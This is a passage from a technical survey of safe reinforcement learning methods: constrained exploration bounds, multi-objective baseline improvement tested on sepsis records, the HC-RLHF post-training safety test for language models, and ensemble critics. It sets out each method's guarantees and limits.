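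If the agent doesn't know any safe policy, it must find one by trial and error, and some of the trials may be unsafe. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* proves that the total violation in this case stays below a constant, however long the agent runs. But the constant can be large. For the robot in the example, the theory allows a search of about 25 million episodes, again ignoring constants and logarithms, and each episode could exceed the collision limit by up to 5.

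The most important assumption in practice is therefore that the starting policy is safe. This is realistic for driving, where the paper suggests a rule-based controller that keeps to strict speed limits, but less realistic for a robot that may walk onto ice.

The assumption of finitely many states and actions is harder to meet. The simulated humanoid in the COP-Q experiments takes 17 joint commands at each step. With only three levels per command, it would have about 129 million possible actions in each state. CSTRL learns about each action separately, so experience with one stride doesn't narrow the margin for an almost identical one. Even in the small example, a cost estimate based on 100 visits has a margin of about 0.37 per step, or 3.7 over ten steps, compared with a collision limit of 5.

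### Improving on a baseline with recorded data

A hospital can't let an algorithm experiment on patients, but it has records of past treatment. Satija, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, use such records to look for a policy that is no worse than the existing one on any objective. If $\pi_b$ is the baseline policy that produced the data and $J_k$ the expected return on objective $k$, the new policy must satisfy

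$$P\left(J_k(\pi) - J_k(\pi_b) > -\zeta \;\text{ for every } k\right) > 1-\delta,$$

with a small tolerance $\zeta$. Among the policies that pass, the algorithm maximises a weighted sum chosen by the user. A badly chosen weight can therefore waste an opportunity, but it should not make any objective worse than before.

This approach belongs to the Seldonian framework, in which a user specifies unwanted behaviour and an acceptable probability of it. The algorithm may return no solution if it cannot meet this requirement. According to *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), the same group's earlier reinforcement learning work had only one constraint, that expected return should increase with high probability.

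Satija and colleagues developed two methods. S-OPT lets the policy depart from the baseline mainly where the data are plentiful. In each state $x$, it requires

$$\sum_a e(x,a)\,\left|\pi(a|x) - \pi_b(a|x)\right| \le \epsilon,$$

where $e(x,a)$ is an error bound that shrinks with more data. It also requires the estimated change to be non-negative on every objective. The proven loss on any objective is at most $\epsilon v_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $v_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that comes to ten times $v_{\max}$, although no loss can exceed twice $v_{\max}$. The theorem gives useful protection only for a much smaller $\epsilon$.

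H-OPT instead estimates each return by giving more weight to recorded episodes that the new policy would likely have produced. These estimates can vary widely when the new policy differs strongly from the old one. H-OPT divides $\delta$ equally among the objectives and requires every lower bound to be at least the baseline's observed return.

#### Grids and sepsis treatment

The researchers first tested the methods on 100 random grids in which an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding pits. A method failed if its new policy was worse than the baseline on either objective. With $\delta = 0.1$, both methods kept the failure rate below 10% for datasets from 10 to 2,000 episodes, although a looser $\epsilon$ increased S-OPT's failures. Maximising a weighted sum without the safety conditions failed often, regardless of the amount of data. Requiring only that the estimated change be non-negative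 failed often on small datasets.

They then used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The two objectives were survival and avoiding treatments that appeared fewer than ten times in the training data. Each cell gives the estimated survival return (higher is better) and the penalty for rare treatments (lower is better). The clinicians' policy had a survival return of 64.78 and a penalty of 13.58.

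| Weights on survival and common treatment | Weighted sum alone | S-OPT | H-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 97.68 / 27.64 | 66.11 / 13.42 | 65.95 / 13.37 |
| 1 and 1 | 87.17 / 2.41 | 86.77 / 2.53 | 86.37 / 2.58 |
| 0 and 1 | 58.27 / 0.04 | 76.07 / 0.07 | 76.54 / 0.09 |

When the user gave one objective no weight, the weighted-sum method did worse on that objective than the clinicians, while S-OPT and H-OPT did not. With equal weights, all three methods did well and the safety conditions made little difference. H-OPT's survival figure in the top row matches one that Satija and colleagues report for the clinicians on test data, so H-OPT probably kept the clinicians' policy unchanged.

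The survival figures are estimates from old records, and no patient was treated under the new policies. Doctors may have reacted to signs missing from the records, which would bias the estimates. Satija and colleagues warn that the results do not mean the policies are ready for use in intensive care. The guarantee is relative to the baseline, so if existing practice is dangerous, a new policy can be equally dangerous and still satisfy the guarantee.

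### Testing a language model after training

The bounds so far control which policies an agent may try or adopt. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, base the guarantee on a separate test after training. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains language models on human comparisons of paired responses, made once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. A reward model learns to predict the helpfulness judgements, and a cost model learns to predict the harmfulness judgements.

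The method splits the prompts into a training set and a test set. During training, the language model maximises reward while a Lagrange multiplier keeps a pessimistic estimate of its cost, the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, within a limit. The standard deviation measures how much the cost varies between responses, not how much critics disagree.

After training, the model answers the $m$ test prompts. If its average cost is $\bar c$ with standard deviation $s_c$, it passes when

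$$\bar c + t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s_c}{\sqrt m} \le 0,$$

where $t$ is a quantile of Student's distribution. Otherwise the method returns no solution. Suppose the average cost is −0.1 and the standard deviation 3. At $\delta = 0.1$, the upper bound is 0.02 with 1,000 prompts and −0.04 with 4,000. The same model fails the smaller test and passes the larger one.

The test prompts played no part in training, so the model could not have adapted to their chance errors. This removes the selection bias that affects critics. A poor training margin makes the model more likely to fail the test but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method returns an unsafe model with probability at most $\delta$, assuming the average test cost is normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large test.

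#### Results and limits

In 30 training trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta = 0.1$, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen about 4% of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence that the rate was lower. However, every model passed the test, so the trials show that training produced safe models, but not how well the test rejects unsafe ones.

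The researchers also compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average cost without a margin or a final test. In single runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, both met the three loosest of five cost limits, but only HC-RLHF met the two strictest. GPT-4 compared their responses to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's more helpful on 55 and less helpful on 30, and more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29. If the two methods were equally harmless, a difference in harmlessness at least this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

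"Safe" here means that the average cost is low according to the learned cost model. If that model gives a low cost to a kind of harm, the test will miss it too. The average can also be low even when a few responses are seriously harmful. About 1% to 3% of the responses from HC-RLHF's models were harmful by the cost model's threshold. The proof also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as those in the test, but people trying to provoke harmful answers have good reason to send different ones.

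### What a deep ensemble lacks

Of the methods with a safety proof, the one by Tokmak and colleagues is the most similar to an ensemble. It draws many random functions that fit the measurements and uses their lowest and highest values as bounds. They used it to tune a real Furuta pendulum, which balances on a rotating arm, without a safety violation. Their proof requires the true function to behave like another random draw from the same source.

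Even then, the theorem requires 93 function draws for 95% confidence that the bounds contain a single true value with 95% probability. For two functions at ten settings each, it requires roughly 1,000 draws.

COP-Q, by comparison, needs only three critics. If the true value were like an estimate from one more independent critic, it would be lower than all $N$ critics' estimates with probability $1/(N+1)$. This probability is 33% for the usual two critics, 17% for five and 9% for ten. These failure rates apply to one action, before the actor searches for actions whose values the critics overestimate.

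The assumption is also doubtful for critics, because they share a replay buffer and so share errors that adding more critics would not remove. CSTRL guards against gaps in the data by giving the widest possible margin to any state and action it has not visited, but a neural network has no such rule.

An engineer can still get a guarantee for a policy trained with an ensemble by testing the finished policy, as HC-RLHF does. If a fixed policy falls in 31 of 1,000 independent test episodes, its true fall rate is at most about 4.2%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 episodes without a fall. This method works for any critic, but the guarantee holds only under the test conditions and does not cover training. Testing a physical robot also risks real falls, whereas a language model can produce harmful answers in a closed test without hurting anyone.
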